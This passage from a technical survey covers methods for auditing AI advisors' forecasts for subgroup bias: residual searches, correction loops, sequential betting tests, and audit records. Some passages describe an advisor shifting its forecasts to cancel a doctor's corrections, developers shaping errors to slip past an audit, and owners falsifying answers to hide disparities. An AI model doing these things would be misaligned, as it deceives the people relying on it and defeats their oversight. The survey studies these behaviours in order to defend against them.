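Testing a single frozen model also requires less data. Suppose the search has found how risk depends on age and sex among the usual 4,000 patients, and gives a weight of +1 to those with a 10% risk and −1 to those with a 50% risk. The average weighted residual is then 0.20. Its standard error is about 0.04 with only 100 test patients, so the test will almost certainly detect the bias. The auditor doesn't need to correct for the number of patterns the search tried, because the test sample wasn't used to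 choose among them.

### Auditing as a learning problem

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues tied this kind of search to a standard problem called weak agnostic learning, as did Kearns and colleagues for their own fairness conditions. A learner receives a class G of groups and a set of cases, each with features x and a label z of +1 or −1. If some group g in G satisfies |E[1(g)z]| ≥ α, the learner has to find a group for which this correlation is at least some smaller positive number. The problem is "agnostic" because it doesn't assume that any group explains the labels well, and "weak" because a slight correlation is enough.

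An auditor can turn residuals into labels by drawing z at random for each case, with probability (1 + r)/2 of +1. The average label is then r, so for every group

E[1(g)z] = E[1(g)(p − y)].

The right-hand side is the bias on the group multiplied by its share of cases. A learner that finds a correlated group has therefore found a biased one. Among the 4,000 patients, the labels are +1 for 60% of young men and older women and for 40% of the others. Someone who guesses labels from both age and sex is right 60% of the time, compared with 50% using either one alone.

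The translation also works in reverse. Any learning problem becomes a search for biased groups if an imagined advisor forecasts 50% for every case and the outcome is 0 where the label z is +1 and 1 where z is −1. The residual is then z/2, so a group's bias multiplied by its share is half the group's correlation with the labels. An efficient method for finding biased groups would therefore also solve the learning problem.

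Ordinary machine-learning tools can therefore be used for auditing, but auditing is also as hard as learning. Under common assumptions in complexity theory, no efficient method solves weak agnostic learning in the worst case, even for simple classes such as groups defined by a combination of required attributes.

The obstacle to this search is computing time, not data. If we define groups using 40 yes-or-no attributes, and can require a yes, require a no or ignore each one, there are 3^40 possible groups, or about 12 billion billion. The union bound used earlier implies that checking them all requires only about five times as many cases per group as checking 200 groups. But a computer that checked a billion groups a second would need almost 400 years.

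Many real audits are easier than this. If each attribute splits the patients evenly and independently of the others, a group with at least 2% of the patients can involve no more than five attributes. That leaves about 23 million groups, which a computer can check one by one. If this exhaustive search finds no bias, the result holds for the whole class, up to sampling error. A faster search that skips most groups could miss a bias, and the hardness results rule out a general guarantee that it won't.

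### What different searches find in the four cells

Suppose the auditor has ten yes-or-no attributes for the 4,000 patients, including age and sex, and uses 2,000 of them for discovery.

A search over single attributes compares forecasts with outcomes in 20 groups. The bias is zero in all of them, so the search finds only chance variation.

A decision tree can represent the four cells with two levels of splits, but the usual greedy algorithm splits at each step on the attribute that most reduces the variance of the residuals. That variance starts at 0.21 and stays there after a split on age or sex alone, although splitting on both would lower it to 0.17. If the auditor sets a minimum improvement for each split, the algorithm stops before the first one. If the auditor forces it to split, all ten attributes look about equally useless, and it starts with age or sex only about one time in five.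 Once it has split on either, the other becomes by far the best choice.

A search over every pair of attributes examines 180 groups of about 500 patients. With that many groups, sampling error could plausibly produce a bias of up to about 9 points, so the four cells, with biases of 20 points, stand out clearly. A check on the 2,000 test patients then confirms these biases.

| Search | Could it represent the four cells? | Does it find them? |
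|---|---|---|
| Single attributes | No | No |
| Linear regression on the ten attributes | No | No |
| Greedy tree that stops when no split helps | Yes | No |
| Greedy tree forced to keep splitting | Yes | Depends on luck |
| Every pair of attributes | Yes | Yes |

Every search method thus has its own event class, the subsets it can find, which can be much smaller than the set of subsets it can represent. The pairwise search's event class leaves out the three-way biases that any check of pairs can miss.

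Auditors can test how well a search detects errors in their own records. They simulate outcomes from the advisor's forecasts, so that the forecasts are the true probabilities. Then they shift the forecasts in a chosen subset by, for example, 10 percentage points, run the search, and record how often it finds the error. Finding no bias in the real data is much more informative if the auditors can also report, for example, that the search detected a planted 10-point error affecting a tenth of the patients 90% of the time.

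### Adding up the predicted errors

Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2023), in *Is this model reliable for everyone?*, sort the test cases by predicted residual so that they don't have to decide where a biased subset begins and ends. If the residual model has learned a real pattern, the observed errors should follow its predictions at one end of the order and stop doing so further along. The search for a subgroup then becomes a search for the point where a sequence changes, a long-studied problem in quality control. They report that their test far outperformed existing ones.

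For forecasts that are too low, one version of the statistic is

T = max over models k of (1/n) Σ gₖ(xᵢ)·(yᵢ − pᵢ − δ), counting only cases with gₖ(xᵢ) > 0.

Here δ is the tolerance, n is the number of test cases, and gₖ(x) is the amount by which model k's estimate of the true rate exceeds p + δ. A similar sum tests for forecasts that are too high. The auditor simulates outcomes from the forecasts many times to see how large T could get by chance. Taking the maximum within each simulation accounts for having tried several models.

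Dominique, Lam and colleagues (2025), in *On the Role of Calibration in Algorithmic Fairness Benchmarking*, applied the test to a combination of eighteen image networks that won a 2020 skin-cancer detection challenge. They used 10,982 images from the challenge, including 261 melanomas, and 603 images from a New York cancer center, including 95 melanomas. They searched for errors with eight residual models, which used each patient's age and sex, the site of the lesion, other recorded details and features extracted from the network. All the tests rejected calibration for the full system and for two of its component networks. To see which features mattered, they shuffled each one and measured how far the test statistic fell. Apart from the forecast itself, age usually mattered most.

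These results give little information about the size of the problem. The tolerance was zero, so the test checked whether the forecasts were exactly right for everyone, and with nearly 11,000 images even a small error can lead to rejection. The importance of age doesn't show which ages have biased forecasts or how large the bias is. The paper concludes that the system overstates risk more than it understates it, but its text and its formula use opposite signs for an overstatement. The false positives it cites as support come from a cutoff chosen to catch 95% of melanomas, and they depend on how well the system ranks images, not on calibration. An auditor who uses this test should set the tolerance δ to the smallest error that would matter to a decision, then report the bias in the subset the test finds.

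### Grouping patients by what predicts the outcome

An auditor who models the residuals has to refit the model for each advisor. Modenesi and colleagues instead group patients who are similar in the characteristics that predict the outcome. They call these groups pockets and use the same ones to audit any number of advisors.

1. Assign whole units, such as hospitals, at random to three samples. 40% are for developing models, 30% for discovering pockets and 30% for the audit.
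2. On the discovery sample, train a random forest (many decision trees grown on random variations of the data) to predict the outcome. Two patients are similar if many trees put them in the same final branch.
3. Link each patient to the 30 most similar ones, keep only the links that are mutual, and let a clustering algorithm divide the resulting network into pockets.
4. Build a second set of pockets with a linear regression of the outcome, which gives more weight to features with larger coefficients. This catches errors that follow one strong predictor.
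5. Freeze both sets, assign the audit patients to them, and compute the average error in each pocket with a confidence interval.

The intervals are simultaneous, which means they aim for a 95% chance that all of them are right at once. Each interval is the estimate plus or minus q standard errors, with the same q for every pocket. To choose q, the researchers simulate data without bias 4,999 times. Each time, they apply one random weight per hospital to all of its patients' errors, then record the largest standardized error in any pocket. They set q so that this largest error rarely exceeds it.

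Each simulation had an error planted in one region of the data, and each method was scored on how well it flagged the affected cases. The score, F₁, runs from 0 to 1 and penalizes both misses and false flags. When the error was small (5 percentage points for yes-or-no outcomes), the pockets beat every alternative in 12 of 15 scenarios. When the error was twice as large, the pockets won 8, lost 6 and tied one. Groups based on the residuals benefited most from the larger error. In one scenario their score rose from 0.19 to 0.56, while the pockets stayed at about 0.7. This makes sense because a model can't learn small errors from noisy residuals, whereas the outcome is easier to predict.

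The pockets did worst when the error depended on a feature unrelated to the outcome. In one such scenario they scored 0.43, compared with 0.75 for residual-based groups. They would also do poorly on the 4,000 patients. The linear regression would give age and sex almost no weight, since neither predicts the outcome on its own, and the forest would find the cells only if enough of its trees happened to split on age or sex.

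The researchers found errors that cancel out in their applications. One application used 48,784 synthetic patient-years modeled on records from a commercial algorithm that chose patients for extra care. The algorithm predicted cost, and the researchers converted its score into a predicted number of chronic conditions. On average, the score predicted 1.35 conditions, and patients had 1.36. But it was 0.78 too low in a pocket containing a third of the patients, those with hypertension and many earlier conditions, and between 0.19 and 0.72 too high in the other four pockets. Black patients were more likely than white patients to be in the underestimated pocket (49% compared with 33%), and within it the score underestimated their conditions by a further 0.61. An overall comparison by race would have combined these two effects.

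A second application covered 20,923 stays in intensive care at 40 hospitals, with death predictions from a widely used severity score, APACHE IVa.

| Patients | Predicted deaths | Observed deaths | Interval for the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 11.0% | 8.1% | 0.9 to 4.8 points |
| Mostly ventilated | 21.2% | 16.9% | 0.03 to 8.5 points |
| Low risk | 5.4% | 2.4% | 1.9 to 4.2 points |
| Moderate risk | 5.7% | 5.4% | −1.7 to 2.2 points |

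Subtracting 2.9 points from every prediction would correct the overall error but make the moderate-risk forecasts too low. The evidence on the ventilated patients is weak because their interval barely excludes zero and would include it at the stricter level that Modenesi and colleagues think correlated hospitals may require. The low-risk finding holds even at that level. The researchers added this analysis after examining the audit sample, so they call it exploratory.

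### Betting on the next case

When outcomes or expert labels are expensive, an auditor may want to choose each case based on the previous ones and stop once the answer is clear. Ordinary significance tests don't allow this, because someone who checks the p-value after every case will eventually get a false alarm. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) solves this problem by treating the audit as a series of bets.

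The auditor tests for low accuracy instead of miscalibration. The hypothesis is that the AI's accuracy is at least q in every subgroup that contains at least a share ε of cases. The auditor starts with a stake of 1, picks a suspect subgroup, draws a case from it and checks whether the AI got it right. Suppose q is 85% and the auditor bets that the subgroup's accuracy is only 70%. A wrong answer multiplies the stake by 0.30/0.15 = 2, and a right answer multiplies it by 0.70/0.85, about 0.82. If the true accuracy is 85% or more, the stake can't grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5%, however the auditor chose the cases. She can therefore reject the hypothesis as soon as the stake reaches 20, with no more than that risk of a false alarm. If the subgroup's true accuracy is 50%, the stake reaches 20 after about 12 cases.

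An auditor can place similar bets on calibration. Before seeing the outcome, she writes down her own probability a next to the advisor's forecast p. She multiplies the stake by a/p if the outcome happens and by (1 − a)/(1 − p) if it doesn't. If the forecasts are right, the expected multiplier is 1. An auditor who suspects that young women have a 50% risk when the advisor forecasts 30% would need outcomes for about 35 of them to reach a stake of 20.

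Bad guesses can lose the auditor most of her stake, though. If she starts by betting that older women have a 50% risk when their true risk is 10%, she typically has about 8% of her stake left after ten patients. The best-performing method in the paper divides the stake among many possible starting points, so that some of it remains once she has learned where to look. It also adjusts the size of the bet as results come in.

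In one test, an automated auditor searched 448 science questions for a weakness in simulated answers that were poor mainly in chemistry. The auditor didn't know the subject labels and had to learn from the text which questions to try. It detected the weakness much more often than auditors with sampling plans fixed in advance. An auditor that knew the weak subgroup needed only about 15 to 25 questions. The method also worked on a system that extracts social information, such as housing problems, from 81 clinical notes. The system's agreement with human readers was 88% overall but ranged from 58% to 100% across 28 categories, and the auditor learned to sample the weak categories.

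Zhou and colleagues also test a second hypothesis, that the auditor's strategy will find and stay on a failing subgroup within a set budget of cases. If the test rejects this hypothesis, the AI passes the audit. They prove that no valid test can usefully declare a pass before the budget runs out, since the strategy might still succeed on a later case. A pass implies that no large subgroup is failing only if the strategy would eventually find any failing subgroup. In the experiments, auditors with fixed sampling plans often passed systems that had a serious weakness. The test was still mathematically correct, because the plans had not found the weakness.

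### Asking only informative questions

An auditor can also choose cases based on which explanations of the AI's behavior are still possible. Suppose an AI lender approves everyone above some income and refuses everyone else. Once the auditor knows that it refused someone earning $30,000 and approved someone earning $40,000, only applicants with incomes between those two can help locate the cutoff.

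*Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (Ajarra and Basu, 2026) applies this idea to differences in approval rates between known groups. The auditor starts with a set of probes, which are candidate descriptions of how the system's decisions differ between groups. It repeatedly draws one person from each group at random. If all remaining probes predict the same comparison between the system's decisions about these people, the auditor draws again without asking the system's owner. Otherwise it asks the owner for the comparison and discards every probe that predicted it wrongly.

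The number of questions saved depends on the class of probes. If the class includes probes that each differ from a common pattern in a single combination of people, only a question about a probe's exact combination can rule out that probe. Ajarra and Basu call the largest number of such probes the multi-star number. They prove that the number of questions must grow with it, up to a limit set by the required accuracy.

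They also allow for an owner who hides a disparity by falsifying some answers. For each question, the auditor asks about several similar combinations and takes the most common answer. This works if each answer has less than a 50% chance of being wrong, whether because the owner falsified it or because the combinations weren't similar enough. It fails if the owner can falsify most of the answers. If each answer has a 25% chance of being wrong, an audit that would otherwise take 100 questions needs 67 answers to each question to keep the risk of failure at 5%.

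The method can't check calibration as it stands, because it discards a probe after one wrong prediction. That works for fixed decisions, but a patient with a 10% risk sometimes has the outcome, so one case can't refute a claim about risk. The guarantee also requires one of the probes to be correct. An auditor could still use the method to find where an advisor's recommendations differ between groups, then collect outcomes for those patients first.

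### Subsets from inside the advisor

Groups can also come from an advisor's internal features. In *Clustered Calibration*, Lavi, Shapira and Rappoport (2025) use the features a model computes for each case, such as the last-layer activations of a neural network, to divide the cases into a few clusters. They then fit a separate correction to the forecasts in each cluster, pulling it towards the overall correction so that the corrections for small clusters don't fit noise.

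Lavi and colleagues compared correcting by cluster with a single overall correction on six tabular data sets, using six model settings for each. Correcting by cluster reduced the log loss, a penalty for giving low probability to what actually happened, in all 36 comparisons, but the median reduction was only about 0.24%. Results from the same data set aren't independent. When the researchers averaged them within each data set, the p-value was 0.031, the smallest their test can give with six data sets.

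The method corrects forecasts rather than testing for bias, but an auditor can test its clusters for bias on fresh cases. The clusters may also help distinguish ignorance from distortion. If the advisor never learned how age and sex combine, its internal features may not separate the four cells, whereas they might if it learned the four risks but still forecasts 30% for everyone. Separation would at most suggest distortion, because a network can represent a difference without using it to estimate risk. The auditor also needs access to the network's internals.

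### How the searches fail

| Search | Main requirement | What it finds | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residual model with a held-out test | Enough data to learn the errors | A subset or pattern of errors | Small errors, patterns the model can't learn |
| Cumulative sum | The same, and a tolerance | Evidence that some subset is biased | The same, and it doesn't measure the bias |
| Outcome-learned pockets | Features that predict the outcome | The average error in each pocket | Errors unrelated to the outcome |
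| Betting | New cases that the auditor can choose | Evidence against the advisor, at any time | Subgroups the strategy never tries |
| Active queries | A correct probe, fixed decisions | Differences in decisions between groups | Bias relative to outcomes |
| Internal clusters | Access to the advisor's internals | Groups that the advisor treats as similar | Differences the advisor never learned |

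With a held-out test, overfitting mostly causes missed biases instead of false alarms. A residual model that has learned noise picks out a roughly random subset of the test patients, where the bias is close to the overall average of zero. The auditor then finds no bias because the search was poor. The auditor can check for this by repeating the search with more discovery data or a simpler model, or by planting an error and seeing whether the search finds it.

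Using the test sample repeatedly brings the false alarms back. If an auditor tries 20 unrelated residual models on the same test patients, each with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. The cumulative-sum test accounts for this if the auditor names all the models beforehand, but not if she thinks of new ones after seeing the results. With betting, she can change her mind between cases if she places each bet before she knows the outcome.

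A developer who knows the auditor's search method could also arrange an advisor's errors in a pattern that the method can't learn. Because auditing is as hard as learning, adding computing power or switching to another efficient method can't rule this out in general. It helps to run several different kinds of search and to choose them after the advisor has given its forecasts. Tips from people who use the advisor also help, because a subset that is almost impossible to find can be easy to test. If a nurse suggests checking young women, for example, the auditor only has to compare two averages.

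## What to do after a pass or a failure

When a check finds that the advisor's forecasts of an event are biased, the doctor can correct them herself using the bias the auditor measured, without waiting for the developer to fix the advisor. After a pass, she has to record exactly which events, patients and dates the check covered. In both cases, she needs a policy for the patients it left out.

### Correcting a failed event

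The standard correction procedure comes from Hébert-Johnson and colleagues.

1. Find a listed event A whose bias b is larger than the tolerance.
2. Subtract b from every forecast in A. Set any result below 0% to 0%, and any above 100% to 100%.
3. Check every event again with the new forecasts, and repeat until they all pass.

A case in A has a squared error of (p − y)² before the correction and (p − b − y)² after it. The difference is 2b(p − y) − b². Since p − y averages b over the event, the error in A falls by b² on average, and the mean squared error over all cases falls by

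P(A)·b².

The limits at 0% and 100% can only lower the error further. If every event covers at least 2% of cases and the tolerance is 5 points, each correction lowers the error by at least 0.02 × 0.05² = 0.00005. The error can't go below zero, so the loop has to end. Starting from an error of 0.21, it takes at most 4,200 corrections, and correcting the four cells takes only four.

| Correction | New forecast in the cell | Mean squared error |
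|---|---|---|
| None yet | 30% | 0.21 |
| Young men, down 20 points | 10% | 0.20 |
| Young women, up 20 points | 50% | 0.19 |
| Older men, up 20 points | 50% | 0.18 |
| Older women, down 20 points | 10% | 0.17 |

The doctor now treats the 2,000 patients with a forecast of 50%, and her total gain rises from 0 to 200.

The repeated checks matter because a correction can make an event fail that used to pass. Once the forecast for young men is 10%, the average forecast for all men is 20%, which is 10 points too low. If the auditor corrects "men" next, the forecast for young men rises to 20% and needs a second correction. That route takes six corrections instead of four, but it also ends at 0.17.

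All this assumes that the auditor knows the true bias, b. If the measured bias is m, the error falls by P(A)·(b² − (m − b)²), so a correction helps only when the measurement error is smaller than the bias. In an event with no bias, any correction makes the forecasts worse. For 80 patients with a 30% risk, chance alone typically produces an apparent bias of about 5 points, and correcting for it would put the forecasts off by about 5 points.

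To use the corrections on new patients, the doctor needs only the advisor's forecast and the attributes used in the rules. *Who's the (Multi-)Fairest of Them All* (2024) describes saving each correction as a rule and applying the rules one at a time, in the order the loop made them. The order matters for a rule such as "women with a forecast between 30% and 40%", because earlier rules may have moved a patient into or out of that range. *Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks* (2023) notes that the corrected predictor is more complex than the original.

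A strategic advisor may adjust its forecasts to offset the doctor's corrections. If its objective is fewer treatments and it can predict that she will add 20 points for young women, it can forecast 10% for them. The corrected forecast is then 30%, and she doesn't treat them. The next check would reveal the bias, but only after the outcomes were in. She could instead ignore the advisor for this group and use 50% for all young women. The advisor then can't influence their treatment, but she also loses any information it has about differences among them.

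### The practical record

Hansen, Devic and colleagues (2024), in *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?*, tested corrections of this kind on nine data sets (five tabular, two text and two image), each with 10 to 20 overlapping groups. They ran the correction algorithms more than 45,000 times and compared the results with those from the uncorrected model and from simple recalibration methods, which ignore the groups. One of these methods, isotonic regression, replaces the forecasts with the best-fitting increasing function of them.

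The table shows the worst group's calibration error, in percentage points, for some of their results. The group correction is the loop from Hébert-Johnson and colleagues.

| Data and model | Left alone | Group correction | Isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical spending survey, neural network | 8.6 | 10.4 | 8.9 |
| Medical spending survey, naive Bayes | 28.7 | 10.4 | 12.2 |
| Medical spending survey, support vector machine | 18.6 | 10.4 | 21.8 |
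| Toxic comments, language model | 6.0 | 4.3 | 3.2 |
| Product reviews, neural network | 9.4 | 4.7 | 7.8 |

On tabular data, models that were well calibrated overall were usually well calibrated within the groups too, and the correction rarely helped them. It did help badly calibrated models, though isotonic regression often did nearly as well. On text and images, the correction reduced the worst group's error in five of six experiments, in one case from 7 points to 2.

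In the survey figures, the group correction gives exactly the same error (10.4 points) and accuracy (83.5%) for all six kinds of model. This is probably because the chosen setting gave all the training data to the correction and none to the model, which the experiment allowed. If so, these rows show how well the loop works from scratch, not how well it repairs a finished advisor.

Data held back for the correction can't be used to train the model. With a neural network on US mortgage applications, Hansen and colleagues got the lowest worst-group error by holding back 40% of the data and the best accuracy by holding back 10%. Holding back 40% instead of 10% lowered accuracy by about 2 points. A doctor correcting a commercial advisor doesn't face this trade-off, because the advisor is already trained and using her own records takes no data away from its training.

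It makes sense to try simple recalibration first and compare it with the alternative on fresh cases. But the models in these experiments came from ordinary good-faith training, and the researchers defined most groups by one or two recorded attributes. Simple recalibration would not help with the 4,000 patients, because it uses only the original forecast and so would give everyone with a forecast of 30% the same new number.

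Globus-Harris and Livni Navon suspect that rounding is part of the reason the loop often disappoints. In every round, the loop sorts forecasts into bins and corrects each bin separately, so every bin needs enough cases, and a badly chosen bin width may do more damage with each round. They analyze a method in which each round trains a model with the previous forecast as an extra input, with no rounding until the end. If the model can add any rule in a class to the forecast, the result is multiaccurate for that class. If it can also limit the addition to forecasts in a given range, the result is multicalibrated after one final rounding. They contribute a proof, and they cite earlier experiments by Tax and colleagues in which the method worked.

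*Multicalibration Boosting* (Ye and Li, 2026) tested the loop in simulations. Correcting more groups and narrower ranges of forecasts improved calibration, but it could slightly raise the squared error when the cells became small. This is consistent with the convergence argument, which assumes the biases are known exactly. Stopping the loop early limited the increase in error. Cross-validation, which tests different stopping points on held-out data, was a reliable way to choose when to stop.

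### The class searched and the class certified

When the loop stops, its guarantee may cover more than the rules it searched. Ye and Li prove that if the loop could run forever on unlimited data, the final forecasts would have no bias against any weighted sum of those rules. Covering these sums adds little when the rules are a fixed list of groups. For example, a loop that searches only men, women, the young and the old stops at once on the 4,000 patients and leaves everyone's forecast at 30%. The sums add more when the rules are small decision trees with arbitrary cutoffs, because many trees added together can describe patterns that no single tree can.

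With a finite number of steps, the guarantee for any such sum h is

|E[h·(p − y)]| ≤ 2α‖h‖/κ.

Here α is the threshold at which the loop stops, and ‖h‖ is the root mean square of h. Each search must find a pattern at least κ times as strong as the strongest one remaining, where κ is at most 1. For an event A covering a share P(A) of the patients, the formula limits the bias to 2α/(κ√P(A)). With α at 0.01 and κ at 0.5, the limit is 8 points for an event covering a quarter of the patients and 28 points for one covering 2% of them.

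κ can't be determined from the records. No positive κ describes the greedy tree search that missed the four cells, so the fact that it stopped guarantees nothing. An auditor who wants to rely on this kind of guarantee should first test the search on planted errors.

### Recording a pass

An audit statement should be more specific than "the advisor is calibrated." It should let readers work out which patients the result applies to and how large an error the audit could have missed. A clinic that checks both recommended actions within groups defined by one or two attributes might include the following.

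| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Advisor | Version 3.2, with the clinic's own list of corrections |
| Patients and dates | 40,000 adults at one clinic, January to June |
| Outcome | Complication within 30 days if untreated, with the method used to estimate it for treated patients |
| Events | 400 listed, 388 tested, 12 too small to test |
| Smallest tested event | 2,000 independent cases with known outcomes |
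| Tolerance | Measured bias of at most 5 points within each event |
| Margin of error | 5 points, for all tested events together, at 95% confidence |
| Secrecy | The developer knew the single attributes but not which pairs the auditor would test |

After a pass, the tester can report that no tested event had a measured bias above 5 points, so with 95% confidence the true bias on each was below 10. The report has to state the tolerance as a limit on bias within each event, since a limit on bias multiplied by the event's share would mean something else. It should also list which events the developer knew about, because a pass on those is weaker evidence about the rest.

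### When the advisor or the patients change

The statement applies to one version of the advisor. An update can change any forecast, and the old check doesn't constrain the new ones. An update can also turn a good correction into an error. Suppose the developer discovers the error in the forecasts for young women, and the new version correctly forecasts 50%. If the doctor's list still adds 20 points, she will use 70%.

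The clinic can recheck a new version quickly by running it on archived cases with known outcomes. For a group defined by patients' attributes, the new bias is the old bias plus the average change in the forecast, so the clinic can tell which groups' bias has changed from the forecasts alone. This test is too lenient if the developer trained the new version on those same cases.

The patients can change while the advisor stays the same. In a covariate shift, the mix of patients changes but the risk for each kind of patient doesn't. Let w(x) be how common a kind of patient is in the new population divided by how common it was in the old one. The new average error is then

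E_new[p − y] = E_old[w(x)(p − y)].

The right-hand side is a weighted bias in the old population. If w belongs to the class of rules that the advisor passed, the average forecast stays right in the new population, and nobody needs to collect outcomes there. Michael Kim and colleagues called this universal adaptability in 2022. Ye and Li extend the result to weights that the class only approximates, with an extra error that grows with the mismatch. They report that in earlier studies, including one of their own, multicalibrated predictors did as well as, and often better than, the usual method of reweighting old cases to resemble the new population.

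The advisor that predicts 30% for everyone passes the checks on men, women, the young and the old. If it is used at a clinic where 80% of patients are women and age is still unrelated to sex, the true average is still 30%. At another clinic, half the patients are women and half are young, as in the original population, but 80% of the women are young and 80% of the men are older. The true average there is 42%, so the advisor is 12 points too low. The four checks miss this because only the mix of age and sex combinations has changed, and they don't cover combinations. A clinic can detect this kind of shift without waiting for outcomes by counting patients in each combination for every pair of attributes.

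The protection weakens when the new population resembles a small part of the old one, because a limit on a group's bias multiplied by its share of the population still allows a large bias in a small group.

Multicalibration doesn't help when risk changes among patients with the same recorded attributes. A new treatment might halve everyone's risk, or doctors might start consulting the advisor only about patients who look unusually ill. Detecting the resulting bias requires data on new outcomes.

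### Patients outside the audited events

For patients outside the audited events, the simplest policy is for the doctor to rely on her own judgement. The check doesn't show whether she or the advisor is more accurate for these patients. Algorithms often beat humans on average in Alur and colleagues' experiments, so a doctor who always overrules the advisor here would probably lose some good advice. She should log both forecasts and compare them once the outcomes are known.

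She can also limit how many decisions the advice changes. Suppose she would otherwise treat nobody, and lets the advisor choose at most 200 of the 4,000 patients for treatment. At worst it picks 200 patients with a 10% risk, and she loses 0.3 on each, or 60 in total. An honest advisor would pick patients with a 50% risk, and she would gain 20 in total. To use the limit, she has to assume only how much she can lose on a wrong decision, and nothing about the advisor's motives. But the limit restricts a good advisor as much as a bad one. Fudenberg and Liang's remedy of disclosing only certain attributes to the AI has the same drawback.

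#### Requirements on the conversation

A third option is to set rules for what the advisor may do to the doctor's own answer. Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Round Human—AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements*, have the human and the AI exchange lists of possible answers, such as diagnoses, along with ordinary text. The human decides when to stop, and both then learn the true answer. The user sets two requirements:

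- **Counterfactual harm.** If the human's list contained the right answer, the AI's list should keep it.
- **Complementarity.** If the human's list lacked the right answer, the AI's list should supply it.

The user also decides when each requirement applies. The harm requirement might apply whenever the right answer is on the human's current list, only when it was on the last two lists, or when it was ever on one. The AI scores how poorly each answer fits the case and includes those that score below a threshold, which is separate for each requirement. The algorithm adjusts the thresholds from case to case to keep each kind of failure within a limit the user chose. It assumes nothing about how the human behaves or how cases arise, but it needs the true answer after every case.

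Noorani and colleagues tested it on a medical diagnosis task with a language model in the human's role, and on a picture-reasoning task with real people. Failure rates stayed at the chosen levels even as behavior changed during the experiments, and tightening or loosening the limits shifted people's accuracy in predictable directions. These results are encouraging for tasks where the answer soon becomes known.

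The limits are averages over all cases, though, so failures can still be concentrated in a subgroup. A 5% limit on harm allows 200 failures among 4,000 patients, and all 200 could involve young women. Complementarity failures are also counted as a share of all cases, so if the doctor misses the right diagnosis in 10% of cases, a 5% limit lets the AI miss it in half of those. An AI that lists every possible answer never fails either requirement, so the user also has to monitor the length of the lists.

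#### Several advisors with different aims

Competition between advisors might protect the doctor even if none of them shares her aims. Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, give the example of medical advisors that each want good treatment but also favor one company's drugs. Every drug has a single maker, so if all the makers sponsor an advisor, the preferences cancel in the average. In general, the doctor's utility u has to be close to a weighted average of the providers' utilities Uᵢ:

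|Σ wᵢUᵢ(a, y) + c − u(a, y)| ≤ ε for every action a and outcome y,

where the weights are non-negative and sum to 1, and c is any constant. She doesn't need to know the weights.

In equilibrium, no provider can gain by changing its own advisor, even to the one a perfectly aligned provider would build. If that switch has the same effect whoever makes it, it wouldn't raise the weighted average of the providers' utilities either. That average tracks the doctor's utility to within ε, so a perfectly aligned advisor would raise her utility by at most 2ε.

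A bias that all providers share doesn't cancel out. If each of them earns the equivalent of 0.2 whenever the doctor treats a patient with any drug, the smallest possible ε is 0.1, however many advisors she consults. The guarantee then allows a loss of 0.2 per patient, while perfect advice about the 4,000 patients is worth only 0.05 per patient.

The switch has the same effect for every provider if a perfectly aligned advisor could teach the doctor the best action exactly. If it could teach her only approximately, Collina and colleagues require that her information and the advisor's be substitutes, meaning that each adds less once the other is known. Age and sex among the 4,000 patients don't meet this condition, because each is useful only once the other is known. The bound is also very loose. With two actions and a 10% chance of failing to agree, one of its error terms falls to 0.1 only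 after 60 trillion rounds of conversation.

The last version is more practical. The doctor tries all the advisors, then uses only the one that gives her the best results. The 2ε guarantee then needs no assumption about what each party knows.

The experiments mostly test whether suitable weights exist. On movie ratings, a weighted combination of 100 variants of a language model's instructions had a mean squared error 71% to 75% lower than the best single variant. On ethical judgements the error was about 52% lower, but a language model stood in for the human. A low average error doesn't imply a small ε, which has to hold for every action and outcome. In small simulated markets with at most six providers, the user did at least as well as the theory predicts, and in most of them adding a second provider helped the user significantly. Collina and colleagues call their analysis highly stylized.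 It assumes that providers reach an equilibrium, that their models stay fixed once deployed, and that the user draws the right conclusions from what she hears.

Choosing by results has an advantage over any calibration check because it separates an honest advisor from the two distorting ones that passed at every forecast value but gained the doctor nothing. She doesn't need a list of events to do this, but she does need to estimate what would have happened to the patients she treated without treatment. The comparison also has to include at least one advisor worth choosing.
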